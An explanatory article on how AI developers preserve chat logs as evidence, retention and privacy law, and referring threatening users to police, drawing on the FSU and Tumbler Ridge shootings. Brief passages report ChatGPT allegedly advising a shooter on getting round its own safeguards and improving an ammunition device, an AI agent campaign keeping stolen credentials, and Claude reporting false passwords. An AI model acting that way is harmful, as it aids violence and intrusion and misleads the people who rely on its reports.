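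*Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reported that the criminal investigation was still open on 8 September. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the FSU shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). That month, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reported a suit by a woman injured in the attack. The suspect's trial has moved from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, according to WTXL.

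That date is 782 days after the shooting, and appeals could follow. A police preservation request to OpenAI lasts at most 180 days, even if the police renew it, so the developer cannot rely on such requests to keep the records long enough. Its own hold should last until a lawyer ends it in writing.

An email telling staff to keep everything doesn't stop automatic deletion, so an engineer also has to exempt the records covered by the hold and then check that one due for deletion has survived. The engineer has to do the same for staff messaging systems, since many delete old messages automatically. The hold should name the accounts it covers, because suspending deletion for every user would break a promise to delete the data of millions of people who have nothing to do with the case.

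### Why a replay cannot replace the log

If some of the logs are missing, putting the user's question to the model again gives only weak evidence of what the user saw. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the service normally picks among the likely ones at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Answers can vary even when the sampling settings turn this randomness off. Servers process many users' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change a word and, with it, the text that follows.

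If the log shows that the model answered a dangerous question, 20 replays that all end in refusals do not prove the log wrong, though a lawyer might argue that they do. A model that answers the question 14 percent of the time, or about once in every seven attempts, still has about a 5 percent chance of refusing 20 times in a row. A user who asked that model five times would have a 53 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

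An engineer who replays the conversation often cannot run the same system. The developer may have retired the model or changed its filters, and a web search will return different pages from those it returned two months ago. Keeping the old model's weights only partly solves this, because the hidden instructions and safeguards around the model also affected the answer. If the developer corrects a filter on day 1 and replays the conversation on day 2, it will get a refusal and could wrongly conclude that the user got one too.

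Replays are still useful for measuring how often a safeguard fails and checking whether a correction works. They can also support a disputed log if they produce answers like the recorded one. The engineer should decide in advance how many runs to make and keep all the results, because presenting only the one refusal from 20 runs would mislead a court. The tests should run in an isolated system that few people can access, since the model may give the same dangerous help again.

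### Getting the record into court

NIST (2006) says its forensics guide presents the view of IT staff, not law enforcement, and warns against reading it as legal advice. Brezinski and Killalea recommend asking the local police to confirm that a procedure for collecting evidence is adequate before anyone needs to use it.

In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. One way to do so, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. For instance, an engineer could testify about how the service logs and timestamps each message.

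Since 1 December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace that witness. The lawyer Gregory P. Joseph explains that Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as a building's electronic entry records, while Rule 902(14) covers digital copies of data from a device or system, such as a phone. According to JD Supra, a copy with the same hash as the original largely removes the need to pay a forensic expert to testify.

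In the example case, a US prosecutor would want both kinds of certificate. The first would describe how the service records inputs and outputs, why that process is reliable, and how the exported files reflect the records in the database. LexBlog lists similar elements for a computer's record of connected USB devices. The second certificate would state that the prosecutor's copy has the same hashes as the files exported on day 0. Before the trial, the prosecutor must give the defence written notice and a fair chance to inspect and challenge the records. German and Canadian courts have their own rules, but they would probably need much the same explanation from the engineer.

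The "accurate result" that a certificate establishes is a log that matches the exchange, whether or not the model's answers were true. In the GTG-1002 case, Claude reported passwords that did not work, so a correct log would have contained false statements. A certificate can also show that a classifier gave a conversation a score of 0.97, but using that score to prove that the user was dangerous would require evidence of how often the classifier is wrong.

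A certificate also doesn't show who was using an account. In the example case, the shared payment card connects two accounts, but someone else could have used either of them. Identifying the user would require connection records, the user's devices and personal details in the conversations. The other side can still object on grounds such as hearsay, the rule that restricts the use of statements made outside court. A lawyer can often answer a hearsay objection, because courts generally accept a defendant's own words as evidence against them, and the model's answers are usually offered to show what the user read, not that the answers were correct.

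### What an incomplete copy hides

Early reports of the Florida conversations focused on the suspect's questions. eWEEK's *Florida AG's OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* noted that it was hard to tell whether ChatGPT had given practical help without seeing its full replies. A defence lawyer in Brazil has made a similar complaint about missing outputs. The transcripts released in Florida do include replies. ClickOrlando (2026) quotes two of them. In one, ChatGPT said that convicted school shooters go to a maximum-security prison. In the other, it gave the usual lunchtime hours when the suspect asked when the student union was busiest.

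Those replies are central to OpenAI's defence. A spokesman repeated to the Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS, that the replies were factual, and said they did not encourage harm. The full text can show whether that is right. The order and timing of the messages also matter, because a factual answer about a building's busiest hours means something different after a conversation about shootings.

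The evidence list for the example case has to include the gaps:

| Record | Situation on day 0 | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 deleted conversations | The user can't see them, but the service may not have erased them yet | Stops deletion on this account before anything else |
| The other conversations, with outputs, files and tool results | Available | Exports and hashes them |
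| Model and safeguard versions | May have changed during the 50 days | Notes which versions handled each message |
| Flag scores for all 50 days | Available, including scores too low to raise a flag | Exports all of them |
| Second account's sign-up, payment and connection data | Available | Exports and hashes them |
| Second account's conversations | The developer never stored them, but the business customer may have | Asks the customer in writing to keep any copy |
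| Call to the business customer | Exists only in a colleague's memory | Writes a note with the time and names |
| Reviewers' notes and the critical rating | In the case file | Locks them, and adds any correction as a new entry |
| Usage rules and review criteria | Staff may revise them after the case | Saves dated copies |

Suppose the user writes in one of the conversations that a relative died at the hospital after a long wait, and that the people there deserve to die. The user then asks how someone could get into the hospital's network, and the model refuses. Four minutes later the user says the question is for a novel, and the model gives a general answer about how hospitals protect themselves.

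The full record of the conversation, including timestamps, could help either side. If the developer saves only the flagged message, police will see a threat but not what the user wrote about grief and a novel. If it saves only the user's messages, police may assume that the model explained how to break in, and the hospital may spend the night looking for the wrong weakness. Saving only the refusal would make the developer look blameless. Without timestamps, nobody could see that the user first mentioned the novel four minutes after a refusal, which makes the novel look more like an excuse.

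Developers should therefore keep exculpatory material, evidence that tends to clear the accused or reduce their guilt, as carefully as they keep the threats. It could include drafts of the novel, a message abandoning the plan, or signs that somebody else was using the account. US prosecutors must give the defence important favourable evidence they have, and German prosecutors must look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence against them. Neither duty helps much if the developer has already deleted the material. The suspended user may not have another copy, and a defendant generally has less power than the police to obtain records from a company.

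Defence lawyers also need to be able to navigate the records. The Florida suspect's lawyer told the court that the volume of material, including the chatbot conversations and the investigation of OpenAI, made the proposed deadlines "virtually impossible" to meet. The judge did not accept that the case was complicated, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026). A developer can help by supplying an index of the conversations with their dates. If it hands over only an extract, it should say what it left out and confirm that it is keeping the rest.

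## How long to keep logs, and what users were promised

An engineer can preserve only logs that have not yet been deleted automatically, so what is left depends on the retention period, the time a company keeps a log before deleting it. The developer set that period, and told users about it, long before the attack. A longer period gives investigators more logs to examine, but it means storing the private conversations of millions of people who will never attack anyone. A developer that keeps chats past the announced date without telling users breaks a promise, and possibly the law.

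### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat then disappears from the account, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it must keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons. Deleting the chat does not delete files the user saved separately. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit for deleted Claude conversations. Both limits are maximums, so a deleted chat may be gone much sooner. Google automatically deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

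The policies differ most on content that a safety system has flagged or a person has read. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for its business customers. OpenAI's policy sets no fixed period. Google keeps chats that people have reviewed for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, but it disconnects them from the account before outside reviewers see them, so a copy might show what someone asked Gemini but not who asked.

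| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; de-identified copies for up to 5 years if the user allows training | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No period in the Gemini notice; reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for organisations' "incognito" chats, unless flagged | 72 hours |
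| API logs | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; at least 30 for the strongest models | Up to 30 days for suspicious prompts on Google Cloud |
| Flagged or reviewed content | Longer where security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Reviewed chats up to 3 years; some data longer for security |
| Date of policy | November 2026 | Undated; the rule for the strongest models took effect on 9 June 2026 | Gemini: May 2026; Google Cloud: 2025 |

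Companies that keep API traffic for 30 days may still log different amounts of it. OpenAI logs all use by default. According to the 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google might log prompts to check for abuse if its classifiers found something suspicious, so an early conversation that looked harmless could go unlogged.

If the user in the example case had spread the 40 conversations evenly over the 50 days, a service that kept all conversations for 30 days would still have 24 of them on day 0, while one that kept them for 72 hours would have two or three.

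### What a developer still stores under zero data retention

OpenAI's zero data retention applies only to particular features of its API. A business that uses only the standard chat functions leaves no stored text. If it uploads files, submits requests in batches or trains its own version of a model, OpenAI may store that material, in some cases until the customer deletes it. Encrypted intermediate calculations can also stay in a cache for up to 24 hours, though they would be little use to an investigator.

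OpenAI keeps images that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, regardless of the customer's contract, because US law requires it to report such material. It also keeps records of changes to users, projects and API keys, which zero data retention does not affect, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. These records don't include anything written to the model, but they could show that a business created a new key the day before an attack began. An investigator should check which features a customer used before concluding that no records remain.

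### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the example case because the developer offers its service to people in Germany. Under Article 5, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires, a principle called storage limitation. Detecting attacks is a good enough purpose for keeping logs, but keeping them in case they prove useful is not. The developer must also be able to show why it needs to keep them for 30 days and not 10 or 300.

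Under Article 6, the developer also needs a legal basis for storing and using the logs. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the developer to weigh its own interests, and those of possible victims, against the user's rights. This basis is much stronger for an account containing threats against a hospital than for other accounts. Article 6 also accepts legal obligations as a basis, but only those under EU or member-state law, so a US court order doesn't qualify.

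Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance when a company no longer needs it. Its exceptions include duties under EU or national law and the need to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A private company cannot rely on a general exception for public safety, so to refuse erasure to a suspected attacker, the developer has to argue that it still needs the chats for safety or that legal claims are likely. Both arguments would be strong on day 0 of the example case but far weaker six months later if the police had cleared the user.

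Article 18 lets users, in certain situations, make a company store their data but stop using it for most other purposes. One such situation is when the company no longer needs the data but the user needs it for a legal claim. A suspect expecting a trial could probably use this right to stop a developer from deleting chats that might help the defence.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep communications records for between six months and two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It also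 found no objective criteria for deciding how long to keep the records within that range.

That judgment limits what governments can require and does not directly govern a company's own policy, but its reasoning matters to AI developers because chat logs contain the content that the telecoms records left out. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed governments to require targeted retention in serious cases, and to order companies to quickly preserve data they already held. A developer that keeps chats from flagged accounts for longer is closer to what the court has accepted than one that keeps every user's chats for two years.

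### Privacy promises and police requests in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had promised users their messages would disappear, although recipients could save them in several ways. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled FTC charges that it had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

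In 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly loosening a privacy policy for data they already held could be unfair or deceptive. A developer that decides after an attack to keep chats for a year should therefore announce the change first and apply it only to new conversations. Most policies already contain an exception for security or legal duties, but a developer probably can't rely on it to keep everything.

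Police can stop deletion regardless of the developer's policy. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), a US government body can tell a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve its existing records while the police seek a court order or other legal process. The statute sets the same renewable 90-day period that OpenAI follows, although it is arguable whether a chatbot counts as either kind of service.

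Police can issue a preservation request without a judge's approval and without giving the provider evidence of a crime. The request gets them a preserved copy, which they cannot read until they obtain the right legal process. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that compelled copying of this kind is a seizure under the US Constitution and should require justification. A request covers only records that already exist, so it cannot recover a chat that the developer has erased or one that a zero-retention service never stored. German police cannot issue preservation requests themselves.

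### The New York Times order

On 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats it had told users it would delete, until the court decided otherwise. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete the evidence.

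OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) told users that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention, and the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that ChatGPT Enterprise was also exempt. OpenAI stored the preserved chats in a separate system. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open them, and only to meet legal obligations.

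OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June, about three weeks after the order. Some users were furious. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, one post on X asking whether deleted chats were really being saved for a judge drew more than a million views. The software engineer Simon Willison suggested that paying API customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect.

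OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in late June. In October the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep some data from April to September 2025, but it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said in October that it was not giving this data to anyone "at this time". The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations from an earlier period, and Stein upheld that ruling in January 2026.

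OpenAI's promise had always included an exception for legal duties, so keeping the chats did not break its wording. But few users who deleted a chat could have expected a copyright dispute to suspend deletion for almost everyone. A developer cannot guarantee that it will delete chats it still holds, because a court can order it to keep them. Only chats it never stored or has already erased are beyond a court's reach. It should tell users this plainly and, unless a court forbids it, tell them within days if an order changes what happens to their chats.

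The preserved chats were also of limited use for safety. If a user had deleted an attack plan in June 2025, OpenAI would still have had a copy in August, but its safety staff could not have searched the locked system for it. Police might have obtained the copy with a warrant, which creates a legal obligation, but only if they already knew which user to ask about.

### Would longer retention help?

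The best argument for longer retention comes from slow network intrusions. The SesameOp intruders started months before anyone found them, so a 30-day log would have missed how they began. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A system that checks each request separately could easily miss such an operation. Older logs can also clear people, for example by showing that a user's interest in poisons began with a chemistry course.

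The known shootings offer much less support for keeping every user's logs longer. OpenAI had already banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, and it found the Florida State University suspect's account within weeks of the shooting. Neither case shows that longer retention would have saved anyone.

One civil-liberties argument against longer retention is that people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and crimes committed against them, often in more detail than they would give a friend. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* argues that these conversations deserve protection comparable to legal privilege, with exceptions for dangers such as threats to life. If people think somebody may read their questions years later, some will stop asking. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013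 revelations about US surveillance, and most readers of those articles were presumably just curious.

Other people may also want stored chats for purposes unrelated to safety. A thief can steal them, a spouse's lawyer can ask for them in a divorce, and a future government can demand them for reasons that would alarm today's users. The Times order is a mild example, since the publishers wanted evidence about copyright, not details of anyone's private life. A developer's promise to use logs only for safety does not bind a court.

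On balance, the evidence supports keeping selected records for longer, but not every user's. The case for a longer general period would be stronger if developers published how often investigations failed because logs had expired.

### Five designs and their costs

A developer could keep all logs for longer. This is the easiest design to build and the only one that preserves early conversations that nobody found suspicious at the time. It is also the hardest to defend under the GDPR, and it exposes the most people if someone breaks in.

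Keeping logs longer only for flagged accounts affects far fewer people than keeping everyone's. Suppose a service has 100 million users and flags one account in a thousand each year. It would keep extra data on 100,000 people, and if one flag in a hundred were right, 99,000 of them would be innocent. That is a real loss of privacy, but keeping everyone's data would affect about a thousand times as many people. The developer can reduce the loss further by deleting the extra data as soon as a reviewer clears the user. The main weakness is that a flag often covers only one conversation, so the developer needs a rule for saving the surrounding ones before they are deleted.

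Another option is to keep safety scores after deleting the text, as Anthropic may do for up to five years. Scores take up little space and can show that an account's messages have become more violent over several months. However, a score linked to a person is still personal data under the GDPR, and nobody can check it once the text is gone. A novelist whose murder scene scored 0.97 could not prove years later that it was fiction. A score kept without its text should therefore prompt a closer look at new activity, but should never be the sole grounds for a ban or a police report.

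A company can restrict who reads the logs, however long it keeps them. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to business customers who previously had zero data retention, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. These controls discourage snooping and give a court a reliable record of who read what. They slow investigators slightly, and they don't stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the data.

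Finally, the developer can leave storage and investigation to the zero-retention customer. This approach grew out of commercial pressure. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. Less than three months later, Anthropic offered its temporary exemption, mainly for customers' own internal applications.

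OpenAI began rolling out its version, Private Safety Processing, on 22 September 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. When a classifier or random sampling selects an exchange, the system encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy, and if the customer manages its own key, OpenAI cannot decrypt the text with its key alone. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that the system's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversations in its own storage.

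The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that zero data retention shifts the burden of forensic work but does not remove it. Many customers will handle that work well. A bank's security team, for example, already investigates its own staff and would want to know quickly if a thief were using its API key. The design works badly when the customer is the attacker, because a front company would receive the alerts about itself. OpenAI can still cut off access based on its own limited alert, but it has no text to give the police.

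A developer could reasonably keep ordinary API logs and deleted chats for 30 days, copy the whole account automatically when a reviewer opens a case, and keep flagged material for up to two years, with a review every six months. Contracts with zero-retention customers should name someone who answers at night and require the customer to preserve relevant records within an hour of a call. The developer should publish all of this in words an ordinary user can follow.

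### The example case under a 30-day rule

This example assumes that the developer erases deleted chats exactly 30 days after the user deletes them, and that the business customer uses only features covered by zero data retention. On day 0, 28 of the consumer account's 40 conversations are live. The user deleted the other 12 conversations ten days earlier, so the developer can recover them for 20 more days. The developer has no stored content from the second account.

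If nobody acts, the 12 conversations will be deleted on day 20. If a German police request then arrived on day 25, the developer could hand over only 28 conversations, and nobody could tell whether the missing 12 contained a plan, a change of heart or nothing relevant. The engineer prevents this by stopping deletion and copying all 40 on the first morning. Under a real policy that promises deletion "within 30 days", the 12 might be deleted before that afternoon.

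The user deliberately deleted those chats, so reading them is a greater intrusion than reading the rest, but the possible danger to life justifies it here. The lead should authorise two named reviewers, record the reason and keep the deleted chats apart from the live ones, so that a court can later judge the decision to read each set separately.

A user who is locked out of their account may email the developer to ask it to erase all their data. The GDPR normally gives the developer a month to answer. The developer can refuse for now and tell the user how to complain to a regulator. It can explain that it is keeping the data because of possible legal claims, without needing to mention the hospital.

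For the second account, the developer depends on the business customer for logs. If the customer keeps its own, they may cover all 50 days. If it has only the encrypted records from a system like OpenAI's, they cover at most the last 30 days, and only the exchanges the software selected. The oldest records expire every day, so the colleague who called on day 0 should ask the customer to confirm in writing that same day that it has stopped deleting them.

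On day 30 the lead and a lawyer review the case. If the police have found an innocent explanation and no claim seems likely, the developer should at once erase the 12 conversations the user had deleted and return the other 28 to the user's control. It should keep a short record of its decisions, without the text of the chats. If there is a prosecution, the legal hold continues and all 40 conversations stay in storage until the prosecution ends.

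## Deciding whether to report a user to the police

A report that a developer makes to police on its own initiative is usually called a referral. In most countries, the developer alone decides whether to make one. The developer can save the German user's conversations and still choose any response later, but a referral rules some responses out. Officers could be at the user's door the same evening, and the developer cannot undo that visit.

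### What US law permits and requires

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, generally bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing what their customers write. An exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), lets a provider give relevant messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an "emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. A developer that turns out to be wrong is still covered if its belief was sincere. The danger doesn't have to be immediate, since Congress removed that requirement in 2002. A plan to steal data without hurting anyone would not qualify, so the developer would need another ground for reporting it, such as protecting its own rights or property.

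Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots. A chatbot company stores and processes what users type, which suggests that the Act applies. But the user is writing to the company's own system, not to another person, and the Act generally lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge was deciding whether chat logs should stay sealed, so the finding doesn't settle the question for other cases. If the Act doesn't apply, the main limits on a referral are general privacy law and the developer's own privacy policy.

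The developer has no duty to report. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* finds no US law that requires providers to tell police about credible, serious threats. Canada's private-sector privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency but does not require it to.

Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, however, a provider that learns of child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards the report to police in the United States or abroad. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and more for later ones. The law does not require providers to search for the material. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026. The duty is workable partly because the images are themselves illegal and software can recognise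 known ones. A conversation about hurting someone is usually legal, and the same words can come from someone planning a killing, a novelist or someone who is upset.

### Broader duties in Europe and in medicine

Van Dort cites Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent for a wider duty. The article applies to hosting services of any size, which are companies that store information at their users' request. If a host becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The crime need not be imminent. This threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI applied in 2025. Chatbot companies store conversations at their users' request, but the article's drafters mostly had posts and shared files in mind, and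 it is unclear whether the article covers a private exchange with a model.

German criminal law makes it an offence to fail to report certain planned crimes, including murder, after receiving credible information about them in time to prevent them. This probably doesn't apply to a reviewer in California, but any German staff the developer has should ask a lawyer whether it applies to them.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In 1969, a patient at a University of California clinic had told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned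 Tarasoff, and the patient killed her about two months later. After the ruling, California limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

A therapist's duty to warn rests on a relationship between a trained professional and a patient whom the professional has examined. A developer's reviewer has only read a transcript, even though people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a therapist. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for a developer to argue that it could not have known when its staff have read the conversations and discussed calling the police, as they had in the Tumbler Ridge case.

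### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. They flagged the conversations several times that month, according to Owen and Hayes (2026) in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. Some messages referred to gun violence. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and that some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, though OpenAI denies that particular executives took part. The company banned the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities".

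OpenAI could ban a user for breaking its rules, but it would call the police only if it saw what O'Leary later described as "credible and imminent planning", and its reviewers did not find any. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that the company also worried about "overenforcement", which it said could distress young people and their families. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that from what he had heard, OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable".

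The teenager then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

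Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February and came away disappointed. Two days later, O'Leary wrote to them that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago". Under the new criteria, OpenAI can judge that a user poses a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June to the police under these criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban.

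*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. The date matters because "several months ago" probably means before the killings. If so, for part of that winter OpenAI had both a record of the account and a rule under which it would have reported the shooter, but nobody had applied the new rule to the old case.

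Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked for such a review. After a March call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said Altman had agreed to re-examine previously flagged cases and report to the RCMP any that met the new standard. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*), and the company does not appear to have published any results. That spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted police to the banned account.

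Much less is known about whether ChatGPT helped the shooter. According to CP24's summary of two reports that the magazine Mother Jones published in autumn 2026, the chatbot advised her on getting round its own safeguards, praised an ammunition device she had made and later suggested improvements to it. The November report relies on several unnamed sources. Corley's ruling allows the parties to withhold, for now, conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, which suggests that the logs contain such advice. Corley ordered the rest released on 8 December. The public record doesn't yet establish which account each exchange came from, whether OpenAI's reviewers saw any of this in June 2025, or whether anything the model supplied played a part in the attack.

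Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved the victims. The police would have had almost eight months, but they might have visited, found nothing they could act on and left, as the campus police did in the Tarasoff case. But the case does show that the rule is flawed, because an attack eight months away is not imminent on any ordinary reading. OpenAI's reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported someone who went on to kill eight people. It makes more sense to report a threat if it is credible, and to consider how soon the attack might happen only when deciding how quickly to report it.

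The ban also made matters worse in one respect, because OpenAI could no longer see activity on the account and the ban didn't alert anyone else to the risk. A developer that bans a user for planning violence should ask who, if anyone, will notice what that person does next.

### The lawsuits and Canada's bill

Families of the victims filed seven suits in California. On 2 September 2026, 30 more people who had been at the school joined them, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew an attack was coming and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). Later that month, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them because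 the case raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

British Columbia does not seem to have wanted the case. Within days it announced its own suit in California, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province later opposed OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI had a duty to report, and the RCMP's investigation is still open.

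The federal government's main response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. A House of Commons committee was to hold at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill there (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

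The bill's duties are narrower than that history might suggest. The first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada requires a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. Social media services must disclose the criteria, "if any", they use to decide whether to notify police of such a risk, how many notifications they made, and to which agencies. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* summary describes this disclosure duty as applying to every regulated service, which would include chatbots.

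A company would not have to notify anyone in either case. A service could even comply by stating that it has no criteria, because the bill says "if any". After OpenAI's letter in February, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national minimum reporting threshold for all companies. The province's attorney general welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what British Columbia wanted (Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

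### What is known about referrals

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. As evidence of success, OpenAI cited two news reports, one about a Brazilian farmer who denies guilt and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI has promised a safety report for early 2027, which may fill some of these gaps, but it has not committed to particular figures.

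The most important missing number is how many of the 200 referrals were mistaken. Without it, the total could mean that OpenAI stopped dozens of killings or that it sent police to dozens of people who were only venting. The total is at least small relative to the number of users. PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* quotes OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users in November 2025, so 200 referrals a quarter would be about one a year for every million users.

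An arrest can follow a referral within days, as it did in Florida after Anthropic reported a user. On 26 September 2026 the woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 30 September deputies had detained her at home without incident and prosecutors had filed a felony charge. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is broader than the emergency exception in US law, which does not cover property.

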